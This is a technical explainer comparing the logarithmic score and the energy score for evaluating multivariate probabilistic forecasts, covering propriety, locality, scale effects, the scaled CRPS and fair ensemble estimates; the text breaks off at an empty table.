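# The energy score and the logarithmic score for multivariate probabilistic forecasts: tails, dimension and misspecified models

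## Probability forecasts for several quantities at once, and how they are scored

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for an uncertain quantity instead of a single predicted value. A multivariate forecast gives a joint distribution for several quantities, such as wind speed at many sites or electricity demand in each of the next 24 hours. Forecasters evaluate these forecasts with scoring rules, which are formulas that turn a forecast and an outcome into one number. The two most commonly used for multivariate forecasts are the logarithmic score (log score) and the energy score. The log score depends on how much probability density the forecast placed at the outcome, and the energy score depends on how far the outcome lies from samples of the forecast.

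### What a joint forecast adds

A forecaster predicts the wind speed at noon tomorrow for two neighbouring wind farms, giving each site a normal distribution with a mean of 8 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s. These two separate forecasts don't determine how likely both sites are to be calm at once, which matters to the grid operator. If the operator is in trouble when the two speeds add up to less than 10 m/s, the probability of trouble is 1.7% if the speeds are independent and 6.2% if their correlation is 0.9. A joint forecast determines this probability because it contains the dependence between the sites as well as each site's own distribution (its marginal distribution).

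Joint forecasts come as densities or ensembles. A density is a function f of the pair of speeds, and its integral over a region is the forecast probability that the pair falls in that region. An ensemble is a finite set of sampled pairs of speeds. Weather services produce ensembles by running a numerical model many times from slightly different starting conditions.

A three-member ensemble for the two sites might be (5, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 12), where the speeds at the two sites rise and fall together. Swapping the first and last values at the second site gives (5, 12), (8, 8) and (11, 4). Each site keeps the same three speeds, but the dependence reverses. Checking the forecast one site at a time therefore cannot distinguish the two ensembles.

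### Scoring rules and propriety

A scoring rule S takes a forecast distribution F and an outcome y and returns a number S(F, y). Lower scores are better here, and a forecaster's result on a test set is the average score over its n cases.

Papers differ on the sign of a score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), the standard reference, treats scores as rewards to maximise. Most newer work uses penalties, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), so its formulas have the opposite sign. Some papers mix the two. For example, *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (Alexander, Coulon and colleagues, 2021) defines propriety for penalties but prints the energy score as a reward. It is worth checking the sign before copying a formula.

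Let G be the true distribution of the outcome Y. A scoring rule is proper if, for every forecast F,

E S(G, Y) ≤ E S(F, Y), with Y drawn from G.

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who believes the distribution is G cannot improve their expected score by reporting a different one. The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

Some sensible-looking formulas fail this test. One is the linear score, which is minus the forecast density at the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery show this with a standard normal truth and a narrow uniform forecast. If the uniform runs from −0.5 to 0.5, a forecaster who honestly reports the normal gets an average density of 0.28 at the outcome. The overconfident uniform forecast gets a better result, 0.38, although the outcome falls outside its interval 62% of the time.

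Other rules are proper but not strictly proper. For example, the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast mean gives the lowest expected score to every distribution with the true mean, not just the true distribution.

### The log score

The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome:

LogS(F, y) = −ln f(y)

Good, a British statistician, proposed the logarithmic score in 1952 in *Rational decisions*. Meteorologists also call it the ignorance score, and machine learning researchers call it the negative log-likelihood. Its unit is the nat. A forecast that beats another by 1 nat on an outcome assigned that outcome about 2.7 times as much density.

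For a Gaussian forecast of d variables, with mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ, the score is

LogS = (d/2) ln(2π) + ½ ln det Σ + ½ (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

The first term is a constant. The second grows with the volume over which the forecast spreads its probability, so it penalizes vague forecasts whatever the outcome. The third is the squared distance of the outcome from the forecast mean, measured relative to the forecast's standard deviations and correlations.

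In the wind example, if the wind speed is 5 m/s at both sites, the forecast with independent sites scores 5.47 nats and the one with correlation 0.9 scores 3.58, because the correlated forecast gives a higher probability density to both sites being calm together. If the speed is 5 m/s at one site and 11 m/s at the other, the independent forecast again scores 5.47, but the correlated one scores 24.9.

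Dropping the constant from the logarithmic score of a Gaussian forecast and doubling the rest gives the Dawid–Sebastiani score. It needs only a mean and an invertible covariance matrix, so it applies to non-Gaussian forecasts too. For such forecasts it is proper but not strictly proper, since forecasts with the same mean and covariance get the same score.

The log score needs a density, which many forecasts don't have. A rainfall forecast usually gives a positive probability to exactly zero, and an ensemble puts all its probability on a finite set of points. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, point out that the log score cannot be applied to an ensemble without first estimating a density from its members.

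The log score also causes problems when the forecast is a density but the outcomes are discrete. Gneiting and Raftery mention a forecasting competition at a 2005 workshop in Southampton in which entrants used densities to predict discrete values. The log score gave them an incentive to put artificially tall spikes of density on those values. Forecasting the probability of each possible value avoids this problem.

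### The energy score

The energy score is

ES(F, y) = E‖X − y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast F, ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean distance, and the exponent β lies between 0 and 2. Almost everyone uses β = 1, and that is the value from here on unless another appears.

The energy score is the average distance from forecast samples to the outcome, minus half the average distance between two forecast samples. The subtraction reduces the penalty for spread. Without it the score would be improper, because forecasters would get the best expected score by putting all the probability on one central point.

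Suppose the outcome is (5, 12). The three ensemble members (5, 4), (8, 8) and (11, 12) lie at distances 8, 5 and 6 from it, an average of 6.33. If the ensemble is treated as the whole forecast distribution, X and X′ can be the same member, and the average distance between them over all nine ordered pairs is 4.44. The score is 6.33 − 4.44/2 = 4.11 m/s. Swapping the second site's values changes only how the two sites' values are paired. The distances between members stay the same, but the members now lie at 0, 5 and 10 from the outcome, and the score falls to 2.78 m/s.

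With a single variable, distance is just the absolute difference, and the energy score becomes the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The usual definition of the CRPS looks quite different:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − I(x))² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of an outcome at or below x, and I(x) is 1 if the actual outcome was at or below x and 0 otherwise. To see that the two agree, note that |a − b| is the length of the stretch of x-values that lie at or above one of the two numbers but below the other. Taking expectations over the forecast gives

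E|X − y| = ∫ [F(x) + I(x) − 2F(x)I(x)] dx

E|X − X′| = ∫ 2F(x)(1 − F(x)) dx

Subtracting half the second from the first gives the integrand F² − 2FI + I, which equals (F − I)² because I is 0 or 1 and so I² = I. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error. It therefore has the same units as the data, as does the energy score if β = 1.

The energy score requires no density, only a finite moment of order β, E‖X‖^β. For β = 1, this means the forecast must have a mean. A Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean, so a Cauchy forecast requires a β below 1. Gneiting and Raftery also give an equivalent formula that works for every distribution, written in terms of characteristic functions (the Fourier transforms of distributions). At the upper limit, β = 2, the score becomes the squared distance between the outcome and the forecast mean, which is proper but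 not strictly proper.

The distances in the energy score come from energy statistics, which the Hungarian statistician Gábor Székely introduced in lectures in Budapest and at three American universities in 1984 and 1985 (Rizzo and Székely, 2016). He took the name from Newton's potential energy. Gneiting and Raftery turned the idea into a scoring rule in a 2005 report, and most later papers cite the journal version, Gneiting and Raftery (2007). Alexander and colleagues credit Székely with the first proof, in 2003, that the score is strictly proper for β strictly between 0 and 2.

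### The divergence of each score

Even the true distribution has a positive expected energy score, because outcomes vary. The part of the expected score that reflects a forecaster's error is the excess over that floor, and it is the score's divergence:

D(F, G) = E S(F, Y) − E S(G, Y), with Y drawn from G.

A score is proper exactly when its divergence is never negative, and strictly proper when the divergence is zero only for F = G.

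For the log score the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, ∫ g(y) ln(g(y)/f(y)) dy, where g is the true density. For the energy score it is

E‖X − Y‖^β − ½ E‖X − X′‖^β − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖^β

with Y and Y′ independent draws from the truth. It is not obvious that this expression can never be negative. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, rewrite it for β = 1 as a weighted integral of the squared difference between the two characteristic functions, which cannot fall below zero and vanishes only if the distributions are the same. They work with twice this quantity and call it the energy distance, while Rizzo and Székely reserve that name for its square root. Neither change affects which of two forecasts is closer to the truth, and the name energy distance serves for the divergence as well.

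The energy distance is symmetric in forecast and truth and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is not. In the wind example, if the true correlation is 0.9 and the forecast assumes independence, the forecast loses 0.83 nats on average. Swap truth and forecast, and the loss is 3.43 nats. The energy distance is about 0.07 m/s both ways. (Nats and metres per second are different units, so the raw sizes of these numbers do not show which score is more sensitive.)

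### What strict propriety does and does not settle

Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score. In practice, forecasters use a limited test set to find out which of several wrong forecasts is better, and strict propriety doesn't guarantee that the better one will score best, even in expectation.

Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen show, in a simulation with one variable, that scores can rank forecasts wrongly when the test set is small. They drew outcomes from a known distribution and compared it with four forecasts fitted to training data: a normal, a t, a log-normal and a Gumbel (a skewed distribution common in work on extremes). When the true distribution was normal and the test set had 1,000 cases, the CRPS ranked the log-normal first among the fitted forecasts, while the log score ranked the normal first. When the true distribution was a Gumbel, the CRPS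 ranked it only third. With a million cases, both scores gave the expected order. The log score did better in the small samples, but this is one simulation with simple distributions, and many of the differences were not statistically significant even with a million cases.

Two strictly proper scores can rank misspecified forecasts differently, however much data is available. Suppose the truth is a normal distribution. Forecast A matches it except that A has zero density beyond four standard deviations from the mean. Forecast B has the right shape, but its mean is off by one standard deviation. About one outcome in 16,000 falls where A has zero density and gives A an infinite log score, so in the long run the log score ranks B first. The CRPS ranks A first because A is almost exactly right. Waghmare and Ziegel regard such disagreement as unavoidable and conclude that the choice of score has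 to suit the application.

### Evaluation and training

One use of scoring rules is to evaluate existing forecasts. An analyst averages each forecaster's score over the same n cases and prefers the forecaster with the lower average. The analyst may also run a Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the difference between the averages is distinguishable from zero, given how much the score difference varies from case to case.

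In training, the score is the loss, and fitting a model means finding the parameters θ whose forecasts have the lowest average score on past cases. With the log score this is maximum likelihood. Gneiting and Raftery call the general version optimum score estimation. If the model family contains the true distribution, then under standard conditions minimizing any strictly proper score gives estimates that converge to the true parameters as the data grow, though some scores need less data than others. If the family is misspecified, meaning that it does not contain the true distribution, the fitted model approaches the member with the smallest divergence from the truth, and that member generally depends on the score.

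A team can fit a model with one score and evaluate it with another. For example, it can fit the model by maximum likelihood and report the energy score, or fit it by minimizing the energy score and report the logarithmic score.

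## Density at the outcome versus distance from the outcome

Statisticians call the log score local because it depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. The energy score is not local, since it depends on the whole forecast distribution.

### Equal density, different distances

Suppose the wind speeds at the two farms turn out to be (8, 8) m/s. Forecasts A and B both spread 10% of their probability evenly over a square of side 1 m/s centred on that point, so both have density 0.1 at the outcome and a log score of 2.30 nats. Forecast A spreads its other 90% evenly over a square of the same size centred on (10, 8), which is 2 m/s too high at one farm. Forecast B centres that second square on (20, 8), a gale at the same farm. The energy score is 1.46 m/s for A and 9.55 m/s for B.

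This credit for near misses is a general property of the energy score. Suppose a portion w of the forecast probability moves a small distance δ straight towards the outcome. The mean distance to the outcome falls by wδ. The score subtracts half the mean distance between two independent samples from the forecast, and this term falls by at most wδ, since moving a point by δ changes its distance to any other point by at most δ. So the move never makes the energy score worse. The log score stays the same unless the move changes the density at the outcome.

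A forecast can put more probability near the outcome and still get a worse energy score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Du, 2020) gives an example with one variable, simplified here. Forecast C spreads half its probability evenly between −1.25 and −0.75 and the other half evenly between 0.75 and 1.25. Forecast D has the same shape shifted up by 1, so its halves are centred on 0 and 2. If the outcome is 0, D has density 1 there and a log score of 0 nats, while C has zero density there and an infinite log score. But C has the better CRPS, which is the energy score for one variable, at 0.46 against 0.52 for D.

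The CRPS depends on the outcome y only through E|X − y|, which is smallest when y is a median of the forecast. Zero is a median of C, although C assigns no probability near zero. With several variables, the energy score is lowest when the outcome is at the geometric median, the point with the smallest mean distance to the forecast's samples, whatever the forecast density there.

### Arguments for and against locality

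Locality nearly determines the score. The log score is the only differentiable proper score that depends on the forecast just through its density at the outcome, up to a constant factor and terms that don't involve the forecast. Waghmare and Ziegel give a short proof, and the idea fits in a few lines. Suppose the score is s(f(y)) for some function s. If the truth has density g, propriety requires that f = g minimize ∫ g(y) s(f(y)) dy among densities, which must integrate to 1. Setting the derivative to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint, gives g·s′(g) = λ. So s′(g) = λ/g, and s is a multiple of the logarithm. (Some proper scores also use derivatives of the density at the outcome, and the literature calls those local too.)

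One of Du's arguments for locality is that the probabilities a forecast gave to things that did not happen shouldn't outweigh the probability it gave to what did. Du calls a score "implausible" if, for every ratio r above 1, a forecast can have r times the density of another at the outcome and still get the worse score. Every energy score is implausible in this sense, but the log score isn't, because a forecast with r times the density at the outcome always scores better by ln r.

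Du also argues that a difference in log score can be interpreted without knowing the true distribution, because it translates into a ratio of densities. If a gambler spreads all their wealth over the possible outcomes in proportion to their forecast probabilities, and a bookmaker sets fair odds from a rival forecast, the gambler's wealth grows at a rate equal to the average difference in log score. A difference in CRPS has no such interpretation. Its expected value is a difference between two squared distances from the true distribution function, which is unknown in practice.

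The argument against locality is that people who use forecasts often care how close the forecast was to the outcome. A grid operator who relied on forecast A prepared for roughly the right wind, while one who relied on B prepared for a gale. Waghmare and Ziegel list sensitivity to distance as an advantage of the CRPS and point out that the log score harshly penalizes a low density at the outcome, however close the rest of the forecast was.

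Du disputes that the CRPS gives this credit, and traces the claim to an older paper by Staël von Holstein with a restrictive definition of "more distant". But Du's counterexample doesn't contradict the property derived above. Going from D to C moves half of the probability closer to the outcome, from 2 to 1, and the other half further away, from 0 to −1. These changes have opposite effects on the CRPS. C scores only 0.06 better than D, and this margin shrinks to zero as the blocks of probability get narrower. In this example, the CRPS therefore gives nearly the same score to a forecast that allowed for the outcome and one that ruled it out. This is a weakness if the user cares about which of several distinct things will happen, but much less of one if larger errors do more harm.

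### Changes of variable

Because it doesn't use distances, the log score is unaffected in the relevant sense when someone stretches or bends the scale of measurement. Let z = φ(y) be a smooth one-to-one change of variables, and let J(y) be its Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of φ at y. The density of the transformed forecast at z is f(y)/|det J(y)|, so its log score is

−ln f(y) + ln |det J(y)|

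The extra term depends on the outcome and the transformation but not on the forecast, so it cancels from the difference between any two forecasters' scores. For example, converting both wind speeds from m/s to km/h adds 2 ln 3.6 = 2.56 nats to everyone's score. The level of a log score therefore means little without the units of the data. Similarly, a model fitted to transformed data, such as their logarithms, can be compared with a model of the raw data only after adding the Jacobian term.

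The energy score preserves rankings under far fewer transformations of the variables. Shifting or rotating the forecast and outcome together leaves all distances unchanged, so the score stays the same. Multiplying all variables by the same constant c multiplies the score by c^β, which preserves rankings. Kernel scores have the same form as the energy score but may use another suitable function of two points in place of ‖x − y‖^β. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, up to a constant factor, the energy scores are the only kernel scores on several variables that are unaffected by shifts and rotations and scale by a power of c.

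Changing the units of just one variable can reverse a ranking by the energy score. For point forecasts, the energy score is the distance to the outcome. Suppose forecast P of wind speed and temperature is off by 2 m/s and 1 °C, and forecast Q by 1 m/s and 2.5 °C. The energy scores are 2.24 for P and 2.69 for Q, so P ranks first. With wind speed in km/h, the same errors are 7.2 km/h and 1 °C for P and 3.6 km/h and 2.5 °C for Q. The scores become 7.27 and 4.38, so Q ranks first.

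A nonlinear change of scale can also change the ranking of forecasts for a single variable. Du scores two forecasts of wind speed, first on the speed itself and then on its cube, which is roughly proportional to wind power. On the speed scale, the CRPS ranks one forecast first for outcomes below 11.5 and the other first for outcomes above. On the cubed scale, the ranking switches at a speed of 11.9, so the two scales give opposite rankings for speeds between 11.5 and 11.9.

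Du concludes that such a score is questionable for supporting decisions, which seems too strong. An error of 1 m/s has the same size at any speed, but the cube of the speed changes by 61 between 4 and 5 m/s and by 397 between 11 and 12 m/s, so someone who cares about power should treat errors at high speeds as larger. Using the energy score requires the evaluator to decide what counts as a large error, and the ranking legitimately depends on that decision. This dependence is a problem when the units only reflect how someone happened to store the data.

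### Standardizing the variables

The usual remedy is to divide each variable by a measure of its spread before computing distances. With a divisor fixed in advance, such as the standard deviation of past observations, the score remains strictly proper because it is the energy score of the rescaled variables. Changing a variable's units then has no effect, as long as the divisor is converted too.

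Standardizing the variables still leaves a choice of which standard deviation to use. Suppose the standard deviation of wind speed is 4 m/s, and that of temperature is 8 °C over the whole year but 4 °C within a month. With the yearly figure, P scores 0.52 and Q scores 0.40, so Q is better (lower scores are better). With the monthly figure, P scores 0.56 and Q scores 0.67, so P is better.

The divisor must not depend on the forecast being scored. Suppose the truth is normal and an evaluator divides each CRPS by the standard deviation that the forecaster reported. An honest forecaster gets an expected score of 0.56. A forecaster who exaggerates the standard deviation without limit gets a lower, and so better, expected score that approaches 0.23, because the division removes the penalty for vagueness.

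Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, remove units another way, by scoring dependence separately. They replace each variable with its quantile level, the probability of a value at or below it. The joint distribution of these levels is the copula, which has no units and doesn't change under any increasing transformation of the individual variables. The scores for the individual variables still have units, so Ziel and Berk advise against simply adding them to a copula score. But converting an outcome to its true quantile level requires the true distribution of each variable, which has to be estimated.

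### The energy score as an average over directions

Reducing the energy score to one-dimensional forecasts also shows what it measures. Let n be a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. The projection n·X is a weighted sum of the variables. In the wind example, the direction (1, 0) gives the speed at the first site, and the direction at 45° gives the sum of the two speeds divided by √2.

For any vector v, the average of |n·v| over all directions n is proportional to ‖v‖, because rotating v doesn't change the average and stretching v stretches the average equally. Applying this to X − y and to X − X′ turns each distance in the energy score into an average of one-dimensional distances. The result, which Kanazawa (2025) sets out in *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests*, is

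ES(F, y) = c_d × the average over n of CRPS(F_n, n·y)

where F_n is the forecast distribution of n·X and c_d = √π Γ((d+1)/2)/Γ(d/2), with Γ the gamma function. The constant is 1.57 for two variables and about 6.1 for 24.

The energy score therefore applies the CRPS to every weighted sum of the variables at once. It is strictly proper because, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, a forecast that gives every weighted sum the right distribution must also have the right joint distribution.

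The formula also gives one reason the score responds weakly to wrong correlations. If a forecast has the right distribution for each site but the wrong correlation, its projections onto the individual sites are exactly right, and projections in nearby directions are nearly right. Only directions well away from the axes have large errors, and the score averages these with the small errors in the other directions.

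### Why fine structure counts for little

A second representation breaks a distribution into waves instead of projections. The characteristic function of a forecast at a frequency vector u is φ_F(u) = E exp(i u·X), the average height of a wave with wavelength 2π/‖u‖ over the forecast's samples. Long waves capture the location and broad shape of the distribution, and short waves capture its fine detail. Written out in full, the weighted integral that gives the energy score's divergence is

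D(F, G) = C ∫ |φ_F(u) − φ_G(u)|² / ‖u‖^(d+β) du

where C depends only on d and β. The weight on an individual wave falls as its frequency to the power d + β. There are also more waves at high frequencies when d is large, in proportion to ‖u‖^(d−1). The total weight on all waves of a given frequency therefore falls as the frequency to the power 1 + β, whatever the number of variables. With β = 1, halving the wavelength cuts the weight to a quarter.

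Suppose the true density of wind speed at one site is a normal density with mean 8 m/s and standard deviation 2 m/s, multiplied by a ripple 1 + 0.5 cos(2πx/λ) of wavelength λ. An instrument that favours certain readings could produce such a ripple. The forecaster issues the smooth normal distribution. With one variable, the divergence of the energy score is ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx, which *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) identifies as the squared Cramér distance. The ripple in the density causes a ripple in the distribution function with height proportional to λ, so the divergence is proportional to λ².

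Omitting the ripple from the forecast raises the expected CRPS by 0.00045 m/s for λ = 1 m/s and by 0.00011 m/s for λ = 0.5 m/s. A perfect forecast has an expected CRPS of about 1.13 m/s. The log score loss is 0.065 nats in both cases, because it depends only on the ratio of the true density to the forecast density and not on how quickly that ratio varies.

Missing this ripple is harmless for most users of a wind forecast. It matters more when the forecast is meant to capture fine structure, for example when several quantities must add up to a nearly fixed total and a good forecast concentrates its probability in a thin layer around that total. Blurring that layer slightly worsens the energy score very little but can worsen the logarithmic score by several nats.

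### Averaging over cases with unequal spread

An evaluation usually averages scores over days and places that are not equally predictable. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, ask how much each case contributes. Suppose the true distribution in one case has centre μ and scale σ, and the forecast has the same shape but centre μ + tσr₁ and scale σ + tσr₂, so its errors are proportional to σ. For small t, the expected loss from these errors is approximately k·t². Bolin and Wallin call a score locally scale invariant if k doesn't depend on μ or σ.

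Rescaling every case to a standard deviation of 1 would not change any difference in log score between forecasts, because a change of variable shifts every forecast's log score for a given outcome by the same amount. Differences in CRPS, for errors of the same size relative to σ, are proportional to σ, or to σ^β if the score uses exponent β. Likewise, with several variables, multiplying the forecast and the outcome by c multiplies the energy score by c^β.

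Bolin and Wallin illustrate this with two cases whose true distributions are normal with mean 0 and standard deviations 0.1 and 1. Suppose one forecaster's only error is to report a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 0.1, and another's is to report 1.4 instead of 1. The table shows each forecaster's loss averaged over the two cases. It includes the scaled CRPS, which Bolin and Wallin propose as an alternative.

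| Score | Narrow case: spread 100% too large | Wide case: spread 40% too large |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.0046 | 0.0093 |
| Log score | 0.159 | 0.046 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.069 | 0.019 |

The CRPS ranks the forecaster with the larger relative error first, because that error occurred where the outcomes hardly vary. The log score and the scaled CRPS rank the other forecaster first.

The imbalance also makes it harder to find the right model with limited data. Bolin and Wallin simulated 500 series of 600 time steps from a model whose volatility changes over time, and compared the true model with versions that had the wrong noise level. The log score and the scaled CRPS ranked the true model first about equally often, and the CRPS did so considerably less often. All three scores are proper, so this gap would close with enough data. For pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, dropping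 the 20 or so segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS but changed the average scaled CRPS much less.

Sometimes the large cases should dominate, though. Bolin and Wallin give the example of forecasting the number of people with a disease in each county. A locally scale invariant score removes the weighting by population, so each person in a small county counts for more than each person in a large one. A grid operator who pays for every megawatt of error probably wants windy days to count more.

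Some cases are harder to predict than others, and meteorologists often deal with this by reporting a skill score, which is the improvement in average score over a reference forecast, divided by the improvement that an ideal forecast would achieve. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even if the underlying score is proper. It is safer to multiply each case's score by a weight fixed before the outcome is known, such as the inverse of the historical standard deviation for that site and season. This keeps the score proper, but it only corrects for differences in predictability that appear in the historical data.

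### The scaled CRPS

The scaled CRPS needs no such reference. Writing e for E|X − X′|, the mean distance between two forecast samples, and using the convention that lower is better, it is

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / e + ½ ln e

The first term is the mean distance to the outcome relative to the forecast's spread, and the second penalizes spread. Dividing by the reported spread made the CRPS improper in the earlier example, but here the logarithmic term corrects for the division. Let e_G be the mean distance between two draws from the true distribution. Since the energy distance is never negative, E|X − Y| is at least (e + e_G)/2. The expected score is therefore at least ½ + e_G/(2e) + ½ ln e, which is smallest when e = e_G. The true distribution attains this minimum, so the score is proper.

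For a normal forecast with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and with z = (y − μ)/σ, the formula becomes

SCRPS = √π [φ(z) + z(Φ(z) − ½)] + ½ ln(2σ/√π)

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. Apart from the logarithm, σ matters only through z, just as in the log score of a normal forecast. The link goes further. If squared distances replace the absolute distances in the definition, the result is the Dawid–Sebastiani score, up to a constant.

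Unlike the log score, the scaled CRPS can be computed from an ensemble without a density. But it needs a positive spread, so it cannot score a point forecast or an ensemble whose members all agree, for example when every member forecasts a dry day. Bolin and Wallin suggest adding a small constant to e inside the logarithm for such cases, and leave open how to choose it.

Their construction extends to several variables: replacing |·| with ‖·‖ gives a scaled energy score, which is also proper. Rescaling all the variables by the same factor adds the same amount to every forecaster's score, so the differences between forecasters don't change. But the scaling uses a single spread for the whole vector, so converting wind from m/s to km/h while leaving temperature in °C changes the relative sizes of the distances and can still reverse a ranking.

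## Computing the two scores from a density or from samples

Given the forecast density, computing the log score of an outcome takes one evaluation. The energy score requires two expected distances, which rarely have a closed formula for more than one variable. Ziel and Berk advise using an explicit formula where one exists, since it is faster and more precise than simulation. Otherwise the forecaster draws m samples x₁, …, x_m from the forecast and estimates the expected distances by averaging.

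### The standard and fair estimates

The standard estimate averages over all pairs of samples:

ES = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − 1/(2m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

The fair estimate replaces m² with m(m − 1).

Suppose the members are (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2), and the outcome is (1,1). Each member is √2 = 1.414 from the outcome. The distances between the three pairs of members are 2, 2 and 2.828, which add up to 6.828. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the standard estimate is 1.414 − 2 × 6.828/18 = 0.656. The fair estimate is 1.414 − 2 × 6.828/12 = 0.276.

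The two estimates differ because the double sum includes the zero distance from each member to itself. If the members are a random sample from the forecast, these zeros lower the estimated spread, and the standard estimate of the score is too high by E‖X − X′‖/(2m) on average. For a perfect forecast, this excess is 1/m of the expected score, so an ensemble of 10 members scores 10% worse on average than the distribution it was drawn from, and one of 50 members scores 2% worse.

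The bias also affects comparisons between ensembles of the same size, because it grows with the spread and so favors ensembles that are too narrow. Suppose the truth is normal with any covariance matrix, and the forecast is the same except that all its standard deviations are s times as large. The expected standard estimate is then lowest at s² = a²/(2 − a²), where a = 1 − 1/m. This minimum is at s = 0.83 with 10 members and s = 0.38 with two.

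Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* defines a score as fair if its expected value, over both the random ensemble and the outcome, is best when the members come from the true distribution. The fair energy score meets this definition for ensembles with two or more members. For a single member, Ferro shows that only trivial scores can be fair, because the forecaster can always find the point with the best expected score.

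Fairness is a property of averages, and individual fair scores can look odd. With one variable and two members, the fair score is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. (It is never negative, because by the triangle inequality the mean distance between members is at most twice their mean distance to the outcome.)

The Python package scoringrules uses the standard estimate by default because, according to its documentation page *Ensemble forecasts*, people who make decisions usually have only the members, not the distribution behind them. The fair estimate suits someone who wants to evaluate the forecasting system itself, and *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) recommends such corrections for comparing systems with different ensemble sizes. These corrections assume independent members. A forecaster who can place the members deliberately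 does best under the standard CRPS by putting them at evenly spaced quantiles, and Ferro shows that no fair score exists for some forms of dependence between members.

### Cheaper estimates

Each distance takes a number of operations proportional to d, so the cost grows linearly with the number of variables but quadratically with the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, there are 1,000 distances to the outcome and 499,500 between pairs of samples. (With one variable, sorting the samples avoids the double sum and takes about m log m operations.)

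Ziel and Berk describe two ways to use fewer pairs. The split-sample estimate pairs each sample in the first half with one in the second half. The banded estimate arranges the samples in a circle and pairs each with the next K. Each estimate is the average distance over its pairs. The table gives the amount of computation and the variance of the estimated mean distance between samples, relative to using all pairs. The variances are for independent normal variables and large m, and the ranges cover any number of variables.

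| Estimate | Distances between samples, m = 1,000 | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 499,500 | 1 |
| Band, K = 10 | 10,000 | 1.05–1.06 |
| Band, K = 1 | 1,000 | 1.5–1.6 |
| Split sample | 500 | 2.0–2.2 |

The band with K = 10 gives nearly all the precision with 2% of the computation. If samples are quick to draw, drawing more of them and using a band is usually better than computing every pair. Computing all pairs makes sense for a weather ensemble, where each member requires a run of a large model and 50 members have only 1,225 pairs.

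Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Probabilistic forecast reconciliation under the Gaussian framework*, pairs each sample with the next one but does not pair the last with the first. In the three-member example this gives 0.207 or 0.414, depending on the order of the members, and the average over all orders is the fair value, 0.276. *Learning joint predictive distributions from observations with coordinate-aware covariance bounds* (2026) draws a second batch of samples of the same size and pairs it with the first. For the energy distance between two sets of samples, *Kernel Recursive ABC* (2018) similarly uses an estimate that takes less computation than the full double sum but is noisier.

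All these estimates compare different samples, so they are unbiased, like the fair estimate. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) explains that the unbiased score therefore has the same expected value for every ensemble size from 2 up, so extra samples reduce the noise without changing the target. This is useful when the score is a training loss.

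Random pairing can bring the bias back if the same member can be drawn twice in a pair. *Learning to Bias* (2026) scores ensembles with unequally weighted members by drawing pairs at random with replacement, in proportion to the weights. Its estimate is therefore unbiased for the standard score but not for the fair score.

### Why the log score has no direct estimate

The energy score is built from expected values, which sample averages estimate directly. The log score requires the forecast density at the observed outcome. For a continuous forecast, no sample will fall exactly on the outcome, so estimating the density there requires an assumption about how it varies between samples. The evaluator has to choose a shape for the density or a degree of smoothing, and the score depends partly on that choice. Ferro notes more generally that converting an ensemble into a distribution means evaluating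 the conversion along with the ensemble.

### Fitting a Gaussian

The simplest conversion is to fit a multivariate normal distribution with the ensemble's mean x̄ and covariance matrix S, and compute its log score. This is the Dawid–Sebastiani score up to constants. For the three members above, the mean is (0.67, 0.67), both variances are 4/3 and the covariance is −2/3. The outcome (1,1) scores 1.84 (constant) + 0.14 (volume term) + 0.17 (distance term) = 2.15 nats.

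The fit requires more ensemble members than dimensions (m > d). Otherwise the members all lie on a flat surface with fewer than d dimensions, so the sample covariance matrix S has determinant zero and the score is undefined. For example, a 50-member ensemble cannot be scored this way on 100 sites.

The score is still biased when the ensemble has just enough members to compute it. Leutbecher and Baran (2024), in *Ensemble size dependence of the logarithmic score*, calculate the bias for ensembles drawn from a normal distribution. The inverse of S is on average (m − 1)/(m − d − 2) times the inverse of the true covariance matrix, so the score exaggerates the distance between outcome and mean. The determinant of S causes a smaller error in the opposite direction. For an ensemble drawn from the true distribution, the average excess is approximately d(d + 3)/(4m) nats when m is large. Keeping the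 excess to 0.1 nats takes about 450 members for 12 variables and about 1,600 for 24. Leutbecher and Baran note that the ensemble has to grow with the square of the number of variables.

They also derive a fair version, which requires m > d + 2:

LogS_fair = (d/2) ln(2π) + ½ ln det S + (m − d − 2)/(2(m − 1)) · (y − x̄)ᵀ S⁻¹ (y − x̄) − ½ [Σᵢ ψ((m − i)/2) − d ln((m − 1)/2) + d/m]

Here i runs from 1 to d, and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The formula shrinks the distance term and then subtracts the remaining bias, which depends only on m and d.

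Real weather forecasts are not exactly normally distributed, so Leutbecher and Baran tested the formula on 100-member forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for autumn 2023. The table shows how much worse, in nats, 16-member forecasts scored than 100-member forecasts two days ahead.

| Quantities forecast | d | Ordinary score | Fair score |
|---|---|---|---|
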